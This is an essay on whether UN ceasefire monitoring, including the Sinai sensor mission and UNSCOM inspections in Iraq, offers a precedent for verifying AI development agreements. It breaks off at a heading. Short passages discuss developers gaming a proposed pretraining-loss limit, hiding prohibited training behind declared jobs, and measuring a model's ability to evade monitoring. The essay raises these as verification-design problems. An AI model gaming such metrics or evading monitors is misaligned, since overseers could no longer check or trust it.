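# UN ceasefire monitoring technology as a precedent for verifying international AI agreements

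## What do ceasefire monitors do, and what would an AI agreement ask a monitor to check?

Ceasefire monitors watch whether the parties to an armed conflict keep an agreement to stop or limit the fighting. The United Nations has done this since 1948, and regional organisations and individual states have done it alongside the UN or in its place. The first UN monitors were a small group of military observers, and monitoring now also relies on cameras, radars, drones and satellite images. An agreement to limit the development or use of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would need similar monitoring, because a state or company that holds back will want to know that its rivals are holding back too. Most writing on how to check AI agreements draws on nuclear and chemical arms control. Ceasefires are a less obvious model, but they offer more than seventy years of experience with parties that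 distrust each other and still let outsiders check compliance.

### Ceasefires, monitors and mandates

A ceasefire is an arrangement by which parties to a conflict suspend or end violence, sometimes with limits on forces or weapons. *Ceasefire monitoring* (Buchanan, Clayton and Ramsbotham, 2021) uses the term broadly to include truces, humanitarian pauses and cessations of hostilities, and counts more than 2,200 ceasefires in civil conflicts between 1989 and 2020. Mediators tend to reserve the term for formal agreements that include some means of checking compliance. According to *Guidance on Mediation of Ceasefires* (UN DPPA, 2022), the handbook of the UN's political department, such an agreement usually sets out its purpose, the date it takes effect, the area it covers, the activities it permits and prohibits, and a method for checking compliance.

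The parties to a ceasefire choose which activities to prohibit, and they prohibit much more than shooting. In Liberia in 1993, they banned importing arms, changing military positions and using propaganda to incite hostilities. A monitor can look for arms at a port, but deciding whether a radio broadcast incites hostilities takes human judgement and can't be done with a sensor.

Monitoring means observing and reporting what the parties do. Verification means establishing whether what monitors observe or parties declare complies with the agreement. Suppose an agreement bars artillery within 15 kilometres of a line, and a patrol finds two guns in a village near the line. Recording the guns is monitoring, while measuring the distance, working out whose guns they are and checking the agreement's exceptions is verification. PILPG's *Ceasefire Verification and Monitoring*, a training sheet from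 a group that advises on peace negotiations, describes verification as a job for a small team, normally of military specialists, with narrow tasks such as confirming that a party has moved its heavy weapons or shut down an air base. Monitoring and verification usually go together, but Buchanan and colleagues cite the Philippines as a case of monitoring without verification and Northern Ireland as a case of verification without monitoring.

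A monitoring body's mandate is the text that sets out what it may look at, where it may go and what it may report. Some mandates come from the Security Council. According to the *Mandate* page of the UN Truce Supervision Organization (UNTSO), the Council called for a cessation of hostilities in Palestine on 29 May 1948, in resolution 50, and gave supervision of the truce to the UN Mediator with a group of military observers. Those observers became UNTSO, the first UN peacekeeping mission. In other cases the parties write the mandate into their agreement and invite a third-party monitor, a body outside the dispute that all of them accept. UN DPPA's definition of a third party includes being asked by the parties.

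Consent is a party's agreement to the monitors' presence, equipment and access, and the party may limit or withdraw it. A government may welcome a mission to the capital but refuse it a particular road, or accept patrols but object to drones. Buchanan and colleagues therefore want agreements to settle many practical matters in advance, including what counts as a violation, where monitors will and will not deploy, what access they have, and who enforces any sanction. The experts whose workshops they summarise did not want everything fixed in advance. One argued for clear technical terms with some tactical freedom, so that the body in charge of the mission can decide when to publish a violation and whether to apply a penalty.

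The patrol in the example of the two guns belongs to a local team. In the general model that UN DPPA describes, the team and the parties first try to settle the matter on the spot. If they cannot, it goes to a district or regional committee, and from there to a principal ceasefire committee for the whole agreement. Officers of the opposing sides often sit together on these committees, with or without a third party. A political body above the principal committee usually oversees the peace agreement as a whole. If a verified incident counts as a violation and the agreement provides for an inquiry, investigators with forensic or technical skills try to establish, in confidence, who was responsible. They give their findings to the oversight body, which formally decides which party committed the violation, a step called attribution. Most agreements require consensus or a majority vote for decisions,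 and a third party sometimes holds the deciding vote.

A monitor who sees weapons does not decide whether they break the agreement, and does not punish anyone. Buchanan and colleagues give two reasons for this separation. A monitor who imposes sanctions stops looking impartial, and may also be in danger, because monitors live and work among armed people.

This model varies a good deal in practice. India and Pakistan coordinate with the UN observer group that has monitored their ceasefire since 1949, but do not sit on a joint body with it. Myanmar's 2015 ceasefire had a joint committee of the army, ethnic armed organisations and civil society, with no international third party.

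Monitoring missions adopted technology gradually. For their first decades, UN missions relied mainly on officers who watched and wrote reports. In the 1970s the United States, not the UN, ran ground sensors in the Sinai passes between Egyptian and Israeli forces. In the 1990s UN inspectors in Iraq used cameras and surveillance aircraft, though their task was disarmament after a war, not monitoring a truce. From 2014 the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) monitored eastern Ukraine with patrols, drones and fixed cameras. By 2021 Buchanan and colleagues could also list acoustic sensors, smartphone apps and AI analysis of satellite images. A year later the UN's disarmament research institute published a study of the subject, *Exploring the Use of Technology for Remote Ceasefire Monitoring and Verification* (Grand-Clément, 2022). UN DPPA holds that technology can support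 human monitors but not replace them. It also advises mediators to consider where the equipment comes from, since a party may distrust a device because of who made it.

### Chips, data centres, training and inference

The AI models at issue are very large sets of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training finds good values for the weights by running huge amounts of text and other data through the model and repeatedly adjusting them. Inference is running the model after training, for instance to answer a user or write software. Both use AI chips, which are processors that perform vast numbers of multiplications in parallel. For large models, both take place in data centres, which are buildings full of networked computers with large supplies of power and cooling. The chips are dual-use, meaning that the same chips can serve permitted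 and prohibited purposes.

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to create a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Large training runs need large buildings to house the thousands of chips they use. A leading AI chip in 2023 could perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so one chip would take 10¹¹ seconds, or roughly 3,200 years, to perform 10²⁶ operations. Ten thousand such chips working together would take 10⁷ seconds, or just under four months. Real runs take longer or need more chips, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

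### What an agreement could restrict

The simplest thing to restrict is the location of AI chips. Each party would declare how many it has and in which data centres, and monitors would count them. Of the possible AI restrictions, this is the most like a ceasefire rule that confines heavy weapons to agreed sites, because chips and guns are both physical objects with a location. But even a complete and honest count would not show what the chips are computing.

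A second kind of agreement would cap large training runs. One detailed treaty design, for a coalition led by the United States and China, would set limits in FLOP and enforce them by tracking chips and checking how they are used. It would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, or that would make the agreement harder to verify. Training compute is an attractive quantity to limit because developers can calculate it before a run begins.

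A fixed compute limit becomes weaker over time because the same compute produces more capable models every year. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report training runs above that threshold. A treaty that set its limit there would have allowed most of the year's Claude models. The parties would therefore need a procedure for lowering the limit over time.

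Agreements could also restrict how trained models are used. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed one such rule. As Faisal describes it, laboratories would wait a set number of days after training before using their most advanced internal models for AI research. A monitor would have to know, hour by hour, what work a model is doing inside the company. That is much less like counting guns and more like monitoring the Liberian ban on propaganda, where the monitor has to understand the content of an activity as well as detect it.

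The last option is to limit capability itself, regardless of how many chips or how much compute is behind it. This comes closest to what people worry about, but it is the hardest to define, as an exchange between two leading laboratories showed in late 2026.

### What exists in December 2026

No agreement in force appears to combine binding limits on AI development with international verification. There are voluntary commitments, a diplomatic channel and several proposals.

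The main voluntary commitment in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, laboratories agreed under the accord to establish safety standards and best practices (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Such a channel resembles the lowest level of ceasefire machinery, where the parties discuss incidents, but it has no monitor to report them. In July, China Daily also announced the signing of an agreement on a global AI organization (*Agreement on global AI organization signed*, 2026).

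Some in the AI industry have called for more than this. On 4 June Anthropic became the first leading laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In July more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, though not for the slowdown itself, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They reasoned that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools to coordinate do not yet exist, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Verification would be one of those tools.

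### A proposed limit on capability, and the dispute over how to measure it

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed limiting AI capability. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, first called for industry-wide limits and a shared metric, as Stanciuc (2026) reported on 23 November in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that a laboratory should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before it passes each successive threshold.

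The metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text in pretraining, the first stage of training, when it learns to guess the next piece of a text. If the model gives probability *p* to the piece that comes next, its loss on that piece is −log *p*. Pretraining loss is the average loss over text that the developer has kept out of the training data, and perplexity is *e* raised to that average (with natural logarithms). A model that always gave the right piece a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10. A lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would set a floor on loss, and no laboratory could train a model below that floor until it could show that its safeguards were good enough.

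Altman and Brockman's proposal is very incomplete as a mandate for a monitor. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that it does not specify where the first limit should sit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in the short commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the two principles as a fancy way of having no limits. That seems too harsh, since the proposal ties the first limit to a definite condition, whether people can still monitor what the models do. But the gaps Constantin identifies are the same points on which ceasefire practitioners tell parties to leave no ambiguity.

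Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the release of OpenAI's figures, published Anthropic's own and offered to work on shared measures. He also argued that pretraining loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The main one is that it misses reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks such as coding or solving science problems and learns from feedback. Faisal reproduces Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

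| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models score almost the same on the proposed measure but differ widely in capability. A limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable.

Kaplan's next objection is that the number is easy to game. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, explains that a developer could evade the limit by changing its training methods so that the loss looks worse while the model is no weaker, and would give up almost nothing by doing so. Kaplan's remaining objection is that companies under a limit on pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk that models depart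 from human intentions. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds, from Anthropic's reply, that laboratories could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

Losses are also hard to compare between laboratories. Each laboratory uses its own data and units, so a reader can compare the shapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves but not their heights. Mowshowitz explains that the score depends on the data set and on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces for the model, and notes that OpenAI admits its sample of unseen text is small. He still finds the measure useful. He also quotes a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right metric but considers it much better than compute alone, because much of the recent progress comes from getting more out of the same compute. McCandlish's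 disclosure supports that view.

Kaplan would track three quantities: a model's capability after all training is complete, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors working inside the laboratories to verify the figures. These measures would close the loophole that o3 exposes, but the parties would have to define three quantities instead of one.

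UN DPPA advises mediators to have the parties keep a glossary of agreed terms, and to settle which maps they will use, at what scale and with what markings, before anyone draws a line for troops to withdraw behind. If two armies use different maps, each can comply with the line on its own map while violating the line on the other's. OpenAI and Anthropic are currently in much the same position because they use different text samples and different units. This comparison is an inference that neither company makes.

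### What makes a ceasefire a precedent

The comparison between ceasefire missions and AI verification has to draw largely on two separate literatures. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) has a similar purpose, using lessons from past cooperation to explore how far the United States and China could verify each other's commitments on AI. However, past cooperation covers more than ceasefires, and the tests that follow are inferences from how ceasefire monitoring works, not a published standard. They concern what the monitors observed, who consented, who judged the reports and the consequences of missing a violation.

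We consider what monitors observed first because it determines which type of AI agreement a case is relevant to. A mission that watched vehicles cross a desert pass is good evidence about counting objects, and so about counting chips, but weak evidence about telling a permitted computation from a prohibited one on the same chip. Cases in which inspectors had to work out the purpose of dual-use equipment are better evidence for that.

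Some monitoring missions have the consent of both sides, while others are imposed on one of them. The Berlin think tank GPPi (2025), looking back on the OSCE mission in Ukraine, concludes that any such mission depends on the political will of those who set it up. Iraq accepted inspections after a military defeat, under orders from the Security Council. The states that lead in AI have suffered no such defeat and can refuse, so cases where rivals consented willingly should count for more as precedents. Unlike in most ceasefires, a government's consent would also have to bind private companies, because they own many of the data centres.

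A ceasefire report normally goes to a committee that includes the accused party, which can block a finding if the committee decides by consensus. An AI agreement could copy this arrangement or let an outside body decide, depending on whether the UN, a new agency or the rival states run the checks. A ceasefire case is informative here only if its monitors' reports led to a decision by someone with the authority to make it.

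The analogy is weakest when it comes to the consequences of a missed violation. Violations are ubiquitous in ceasefires, as the practitioners whom Buchanan and colleagues consulted observed, and much of the monitors' value lies in keeping small breaches from growing into large ones. A truce can survive a burst of gunfire that nobody recorded, but a prohibited training run leaves behind a model that its owner can copy and keep, and finding out later does not undo it. How serious a miss is therefore depends on its scale. A hundred hidden chips of the kind in the arithmetic above would need more than thirty years to perform 10²⁶ operations, which is more compute than most of the Claude models of 2026 took, while ten thousand would need four months.

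## Can sensors produce evidence that two hostile states both accept?

From February 1976 to January 1980, American civilians ran a network of ground sensors in the Sinai desert between the armies of Egypt and Israel, which had fought a war in 1973. Both governments received the same reports of what the Americans detected. Vannoni (1998), in *Sensors in the Sinai*, calls this cooperative monitoring, in which the parties to an agreement collect and analyse information with equipment that all of them may use, and share the data with every party. He wrote it at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory with a centre devoted to such systems, so his favourable verdict needs checking against other accounts.

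### The bargain over the passes

The Giddi and Mitla passes cut through a ridge about 30 kilometres east of the Suez Canal. Armies' supply trucks need firm ground, and much of the surrounding land is dune or broken rock. When Egypt attacked across the canal in October 1973, Israel's supplies and reinforcements came west through the passes. Israel still held them after the war, along with an electronic listening station at the western end of the Giddi. Egypt wanted the territory back. Shimon Peres, Israel's defence minister, objected in March 1975 that Israel needed twelve hours' warning of an attack and that the proposed terms would give it only six.

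Negotiations broke down that month. Israel wanted Egypt to renounce belligerency formally, which President Anwar Sadat could not do without seeming to abandon the other Arab states. Sadat also refused to let Israel keep its station. In June he told US President Gerald Ford that he might accept Americans there instead. This led to the Sinai II agreement, which Egypt and Israel signed on 4 September 1975. Israel withdrew from the passes but kept its station, and the United States paid $13 million for a matching Egyptian one. The agreement also provided for up to 200 American civilians to watch the passes.

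Israel asked for Americans because it did not trust the UN to stay. In 1967 a UN force had left the Sinai at Egypt's request, and war followed within weeks. Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, brokered the deal. According to the State Department's account, *Genesis of the U.S. Sinai Support Mission*, he did not want Americans to do the job and agreed only when it became clear that there would be no deal otherwise.

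### Who did what

The UN supplied most of the people. Its second Emergency Force in the Sinai, UNEF II, had about 4,200 troops, plus 124 observers from UNTSO. They controlled entry to the buffer zone between the two armies and patrolled inside it. Each army could keep no more than 8,000 men, 75 tanks and 72 artillery pieces in its strip beside the buffer zone. UN teams inspected these strips every two weeks, and either party could demand an extra inspection within 24 hours.

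The United States ran the sensors through the Sinai Field Mission, which had State Department managers and staff mostly from E-Systems, a Texas contractor. The mission monitored 620 square kilometres around the passes. Its officers also stood at the gates of the Egyptian and Israeli stations and inspected inside for prohibited weapons. US aircraft photographed the whole area every seven to ten days and gave the results to Egypt, Israel and the UN, though Vannoni notes that the Americans filtered the information first. Wayne White, one of the mission's liaison officers, recalls in ADST's *Sinai Reader*, a collection of interviews with American diplomats, that the commander of the Egyptian station had covered his office walls with these photographs.

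Egypt and Israel also watched each other directly. Each could staff its station with up to 250 people and fly reconnaissance aircraft up to the middle of the buffer zone, and neither had to share what it learned. From its station, each could see deep into the other's territory, while the American sensors covered only the passes. Owen Roberts, the mission's deputy director, told ADST that the design was sound because no state would depend on a third party to warn it of an attack. He compared the mission's job to a referee's.

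### From a tremor in the sand to the joint commission

The mission installed between 200 and 300 sensors, most of them in four fields at the ends of the two passes. It began with only seismic sensors and added other types later.

| Sensor | What it responds to | Reach, or what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | Vibration in the ground | Vehicles at up to 500 m, people at up to 50 m |
| Acoustic | Sound, after repeated seismic signals | Vehicles at up to 100 m, people at up to 30 m |
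| Magnetic | Moving iron or steel | A truck at 15 to 20 m, a person with a rifle at 3 to 4 m |
| Strain cable | Pressure on a buried cable | A signal proportional to weight |
| Infrared | Something crossing a road or path | Direction of travel |
| Television camera | Light | A picture of the one field that no watch station overlooked |

The sensor types complemented each other because each had different limits. Gazelles and grazing camels shake the ground much as people on foot do, so a seismic sensor alone could not distinguish the animals from people. A microphone let the operator listen, and a magnetic sensor reacted to a rifle but not to a camel. The mission also laid seismic sensors in rows of three at right angles to the road. A heavy vehicle set off the more distant ones as well, which gave a rough idea of its weight. About 5 per cent of the sensor equipment failed in the first six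 months, but because the sensors overlapped, this had little effect on the system.

Suppose a truck drives into the Mitla Pass at night without permission. The nearest sensor sends a radio signal to a watch station, where a recorder marks a moving strip of paper. Two operators estimate the number, weight, speed and direction of the vehicles from the pattern of marks. They then look for the truck through a night-vision device, which can pick out a vehicle up to 5 kilometres away (binoculars reach 20 kilometres by day). The UN has told the mission which movements to expect, so the operators can tell whether this one was expected. If they cannot identify the truck, a UN patrol goes to intercept it.

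Once the operators decide that the truck has no right to be there, they radio the State Department officer on duty at the base camp. The officer signs a report and sends it by teletype to Egypt, Israel and the UN at the same time, and it can arrive within five minutes of the event. The Americans had planned to send reports only to the two national stations and UN headquarters in the field, but Egypt and Israel insisted on direct lines to their defence authorities as well.

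The last step was the joint commission, a standing body of Egyptian and Israeli representatives chaired by the UN's chief coordinator in the region. It met in the buffer zone, and either party could call a special meeting within 24 hours. It considered reports from the Americans, the UN and the parties. Its rules required the parties to discuss problems in order to reach agreement but provided for neither a vote nor a penalty, so a party could reject a finding indefinitely. Vannoni reports that the violations were all fairly minor and that the commission resolved them easily.

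### What the 90 violations do and do not measure

The mission reported 90 violations before the system closed on 25 January 1980. It attributed 67 to Israel and 2 to Egypt. The other 21 involved 19 unidentified aircraft and 2 intrusions by unidentified people. The sensors registered about 200 activations a day, or about 287,000 over 1,433 days, which is roughly 3,200 for each reported violation. The system cost $92.7 million, or about $1 million per violation.

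About 6,000 vehicles a month, or about 200 a day, drove through the sensor fields, and nearly all had permission. A sensor that registered one of them was working correctly, so 3,200 to 1 is not a false-alarm rate. There were also false alarms. Winter fog set sensors off, and rodents gnawed the connectors for the salt left by sweaty hands until the technicians started wearing gloves. The published figures do not separate false alarms from permitted traffic.

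The calculation should also exclude violations by aircraft, which staff usually caught by eye. They timed each plane and took compass bearings from different posts to work out its course. Russell Sveda, another liaison officer, told ADST that most of the violations he helped to report were by aircraft. If he remembered correctly, the number of activations per violation caught by a ground sensor was more than double the headline figure.

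The ratio does show that the operators had little room for error. If they had mistaken permitted traffic for a violation once in every thousand activations, they would have made about 287 false accusations, three times the number of violations they reported. Few governments would keep trusting such a monitor. Crude sensors were good enough because the operators could check each signal with a telescope, a television picture or a patrol.

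Nobody knows how many violations the mission missed. Sveda remembered an Israeli general cheerfully telling the Americans that they had missed a lot. White described Israeli vehicles driving about a mile into the buffer zone during a three-day storm. An Argentine major with the UN force reported the tracks. The sensors also could not show whether someone had tampered with them, although staff regularly walked and drove through the fields to test them.

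The placement of the sensors helps explain Israel's much larger share of the violations. The eastern sensor fields lay right against the Israeli line, so a driver who strayed across it set them off at once. The western fields began about 8 kilometres from the Egyptian line, so an Egyptian driver could make the same mistake without anyone noticing. Roberts thought that Israeli soldiers were also more inclined to test the rules. He may have been right, but the totals cannot show it, because the two sides were not observed equally. Monitors of an AI agreement would have the same problem if they had better access to one country's data centres, and that country would have reason to call the results unfair.

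### How far the parties accepted the evidence

The sensors were sometimes most useful when they detected nothing. Roberts told ADST that one night an Israeli major telephoned to say that three Egyptian helicopters were inside the buffer zone and that his side would shoot them down if the Americans did not get them out. A low-flying helicopter shakes the ground hard, but no sensor had reacted. One of the watch stations could see blinking red lights about 30 miles away, over the Suez Canal. Roberts asked the Israeli listening station to look, and its staff confirmed the position and agreed to inform Tel Aviv. The matter ended there because Israel could check the mission's claim with its own equipment and did not have to take its word.

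A dispute over a bazooka went less smoothly. An American officer at the gate of the Israeli station saw one in the back of a pickup truck, and the driver hurried off when the officer pointed it out. About half an hour later, the station's commander produced a mock-up and said it was what the officer had seen. The officer was a former Marine who had stood within four feet of the weapon, so the mission reported a violation to all parties and demanded the bazooka.

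The mission then closed the station to all traffic on a Friday, when about a hundred Israelis were due to go home for the Sabbath and as many were on their way to replace them. The mission had no written authority to do this, and its director did not ask Washington because he expected officials there to put politics first. A UN checkpoint held up the relief convoy while waiting for instructions. By dusk Israel had handed over the bazooka. Roberts learned much later that Israel had stored prohibited weapons at the station before the Americans arrived, in case the agreement failed.

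This case involved no sensors. The evidence was one man's word, and Israel gave way only because the mission controlled the gate. Roberts also recalled that Israel almost never admitted to a violation. Acceptance in the Sinai therefore meant only that both governments let the reports stand and usually corrected what they were doing, and that neither used a disputed finding as a reason to leave the agreement. That was enough to keep the truce, but it did not require the two governments to agree on the facts.

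It is also unclear how much of this acceptance was due to the sensors. The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government programmes for Congress, visited in 1977 and concluded in *An Evaluation of the U.S. Early Warning System in the Sinai* (1977) that the mission had met the terms set for it. But in passages that Vannoni quotes, GAO rated the surveillance less important than the presence of Americans, and said that both parties trusted only the United States to run the system. The Defense Department had advised that the sensors could work without watch stations and with far fewer people. When American officials asked in 1977 about hiring staff from other countries, Egypt and Israel both refused.

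General Ensio Siilasvuo, who commanded UNEF II and then became the UN's chief coordinator, was more dismissive. He wrote in his memoirs that the mission covered a tiny part of the desert, from hills that were not the best ones, with old-fashioned equipment, but he conceded that its presence strongly discouraged attacks. Vannoni replies that simple equipment was an advantage. The sensors were unclassified and sent their signals unencrypted, so neither side had to wonder whether they were secretly gathering intelligence. That is a good answer about the equipment, but it does not address GAO's point about the operators.

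Roberts thought that the UN could not have done the job. He described five national contingents that could not radio one another and sent in conflicting reports of the same aircraft, so the UN commander might need two or three days to reach a conclusion. Roberts was an officer of the rival organisation and hardly neutral, but a jet could reach either capital in minutes, so a report that took five minutes was clearly more useful than one that took three days.

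### Why it worked, and whether it brought peace

Geography made monitoring much easier. In places the passes are only about 120 metres wide, so a few hundred sensors could watch the routes that a large force would have had to use. Violations were also easy to recognise. Armed forces other than the UN's had no legitimate reason to be in the passes, so an operator who saw a tank did not need to determine its purpose. According to *Genesis of the U.S. Sinai Support Mission*, deciding whether something was a violation seldom required any discretion.

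Sharing the reports removed another source of suspicion, since neither government had to wonder what the Americans had told the other. The mission was careful to be fair even in small things, and housed its director's family in Cairo and his deputy's in Jerusalem. Most importantly, Egypt and Israel both wanted the arrangement to last, because it returned territory to Egypt and gave Israel a barrier against another surprise attack.

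Vannoni goes further and calls the increased confidence from UN and US monitoring a major contributor to the peace treaty of March 1979. Itshak Lederman, an Israeli officer who studied the agreements for his doctorate, reached a similar view. Peres said that the American presence had done more to reduce tensions than any other part of Sinai II, though it had been largely his own idea. Both governments also gave some evidence that they valued the monitoring when a Soviet veto ended UNEF II's mandate in July 1979 and they asked the Americans to stay and take over its inspections.

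But there are other good explanations for the peace. Sadat had broken with the Soviet Union and could not easily fight another war without its weapons, and American support might win back the Sinai without one. Sveda thought the Egyptians were simply tired of fighting Israel. William Kontos, who directed the programme from Washington, gave the mission much of the credit but told ADST that American money mattered too, including several hundred million dollars to replace two Israeli airbases. President Jimmy Carter also spent 13 days at Camp David in 1978 mediating between the two leaders.

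The timing is a reason not to give the sensors too much credit. Egypt and Israel had already kept the first Sinai agreement, signed in January 1974, when UN patrols and American flights monitored it without ground sensors. The peace also held after the sensors in the passes shut down in 1980, and the multinational force that took over in 1982 used watch stations and inspections but no remote sensors. Vannoni himself says that states generally keep such agreements when it is in their political interest.

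Israel would probably not have left the passes in 1975 without American monitors, and their presence made it safer for both sides to keep negotiating. This narrow claim is better supported than a general one about how much monitoring contributes to peace, which would require comparing many ceasefires.

### Which of these conditions AI development shares

None of these accounts of the Sinai discusses AI, so the comparison is an inference. The closest match is with the passes, where the mission concentrated on two roads. Similarly, the largest training runs usually take place in a small number of large data centres, so a monitor could concentrate on those buildings and would not have to watch a whole country. Remote sensing would be used to detect that such a building exists or is drawing power.

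Some of the other conditions in the Sinai are harder to reproduce. The Americans could report a truck's position to both sides because it revealed few secrets, but detailed records from a data centre might expose a company's methods or its customers' data. Egypt and Israel also both trusted an outside power that could pay them to cooperate. If the United States and China were the main parties to an AI agreement, it is hard to see who could fill that role.

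The biggest difference is what the monitor has to recognise. Sinai operators had a mild version of this problem, because many permitted and prohibited vehicles came from the same manufacturers. The operators told the vehicles apart by their markings and by the UN's notice of expected traffic. An AI agreement could copy the second method by making companies declare large computing jobs in advance, so that an undeclared job would stand out. But because the chips are dual-use, a company could declare a permitted job and run a prohibited one that used about as much power. A power sensor, like the seismic sensor in the sand, would show that something was happening but not what it was. Sinai operators could then look through a telescope, but an AI monitor would need a way to check the computation itself. It would also have to make very few mistakes, because a busy data centre may run far more than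 200 jobs a day.

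## What can inspectors establish when the inspected state conceals its work?

Egypt and Israel both wanted outsiders to watch the Sinai passes, and the monitors there knew where to look. Iraq after 1991 was a much harder case. It had just lost a war, and the UN Security Council had ordered it to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but its government hid much of what it had. For more than seven years, UN inspectors tried to find out what Iraq owned and what its factories were for. They had wider legal powers than any earlier international inspectors, so the case is a good test of what inspection can achieve against a government determined to deceive.

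### Access by order of the Security Council

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a coalition led by the United States drove it out early the next year. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991), adopted on 3 April, set the ceasefire terms. Iraq had to give up all chemical and biological weapons, all missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres, and everything it could use to make nuclear weapons. It had 15 days to declare the location, amount and type of every such item. The formal ceasefire began only when Iraq accepted these terms, and the embargo on its exports would end only when the Council agreed that Iraq had met them.

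The UN Security Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to deal with Iraq's missiles and chemical and biological weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, handled the nuclear work. Both could visit places Iraq had not declared if UNSCOM named them.

During the 1980s, the IAEA checked Iraq's declared nuclear sites but missed a secret weapons programme that cost up to $5 billion. Garry Dillon, who later led the agency's team in Iraq, estimated that it spent about ten person-days a year on inspections there in that decade. His account appears in the Carnegie Endowment's *Iraq* (2002), a collection of papers by former inspectors and other specialists.

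UN officials wrote the detailed rules in May 1991. Inspectors could go anywhere without notice, copy or keep documents, interview staff, take samples, fly over the country and install cameras. Iraq rejected the rules as an infringement of its sovereignty, then accepted them on 14 May under heavy pressure from the Council, including an implicit threat of renewed force. Tucker (1996), who had served as an UNSCOM inspector, concludes in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* that no negotiated system could be as intrusive, because the winners of a war imposed this one on the loser. A government that negotiates freely will want enough warning to protect military and business secrets unrelated to the inspection.

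Inspectors in Iraq therefore had close to the most access possible. They might still have learned more from a willing host, which can answer questions that no search would settle. David Albright, a physicist who worked with the IAEA team, argued in the Carnegie collection that inspectors should not have to use elaborate ruses to get information, and that the cat-and-mouse game in Iraq was unsustainable.

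### What false declarations revealed

The Council had expected Iraq to disclose its weapons, UNSCOM to verify the disclosure, and the weapons then to be destroyed under supervision, according to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of its part in the 2003 war. The plan failed at the start because Iraq's first declarations left out its nuclear and biological weapons programmes entirely. When inspectors proved that something was missing, Iraq admitted that item and claimed there was nothing more. Tucker observes that Iraq's declarations gradually came to resemble Western intelligence assessments. In response, the inspectors stopped telling Iraq everything they knew.

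Even a false declaration gave inspectors something to test. Iraq said that only 10 scientists had worked on biological warfare, and only on defensive research. UNSCOM noticed that the list included senior officials and technical staff but hardly anyone in between, and concluded that Iraq was hiding the middle managers. It eventually established that more than 150 scientists and senior technicians had taken part.

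UNSCOM also calculated what it called a material balance. For each weapon or material, it took the amount that Iraq had made or imported and subtracted the amount that it could confirm Iraq had used or destroyed. Whatever remained was unaccounted for. Foreign suppliers told UNSCOM that in 1988 Iraq had imported nearly 39 tons of growth medium, a nutrient mixture for culturing bacteria. UNSCOM could account for 22 tons, which left 17.

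Iraq said that the missing 17 tons of growth medium had gone to four regional clinics, all of which had burned down in riots. But Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kilograms of growth medium a year, so 17 tons would have lasted them at least 85 years. Most of it was not the kind that hospitals use. It had also come in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, whereas hospitals buy packs of a kilogram or less because the medium spoils soon after opening.

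Iraqi records show that this arithmetic had an effect. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a study that draws on recordings of President Saddam Hussein's meetings, describes a discussion in May 1995 about the 17 tons. Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of the weapons programmes, asked how Iraq could close the matter without revealing too much. On 1 July Iraq admitted for the first time that it had had an offensive biological weapons programme, but it still denied having put the agents into weapons. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* attributes the admission to the inspectors' evidence.

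This method would carry over well to AI chips. A monitor could compare chip makers' sales records with the number of chips each country declares, and ask about any difference. But a material balance shows only that something is missing from the accounts, not where it is or whether it still exists. This limitation later had serious consequences in Iraq.

### Aircraft, informants and the calutrons

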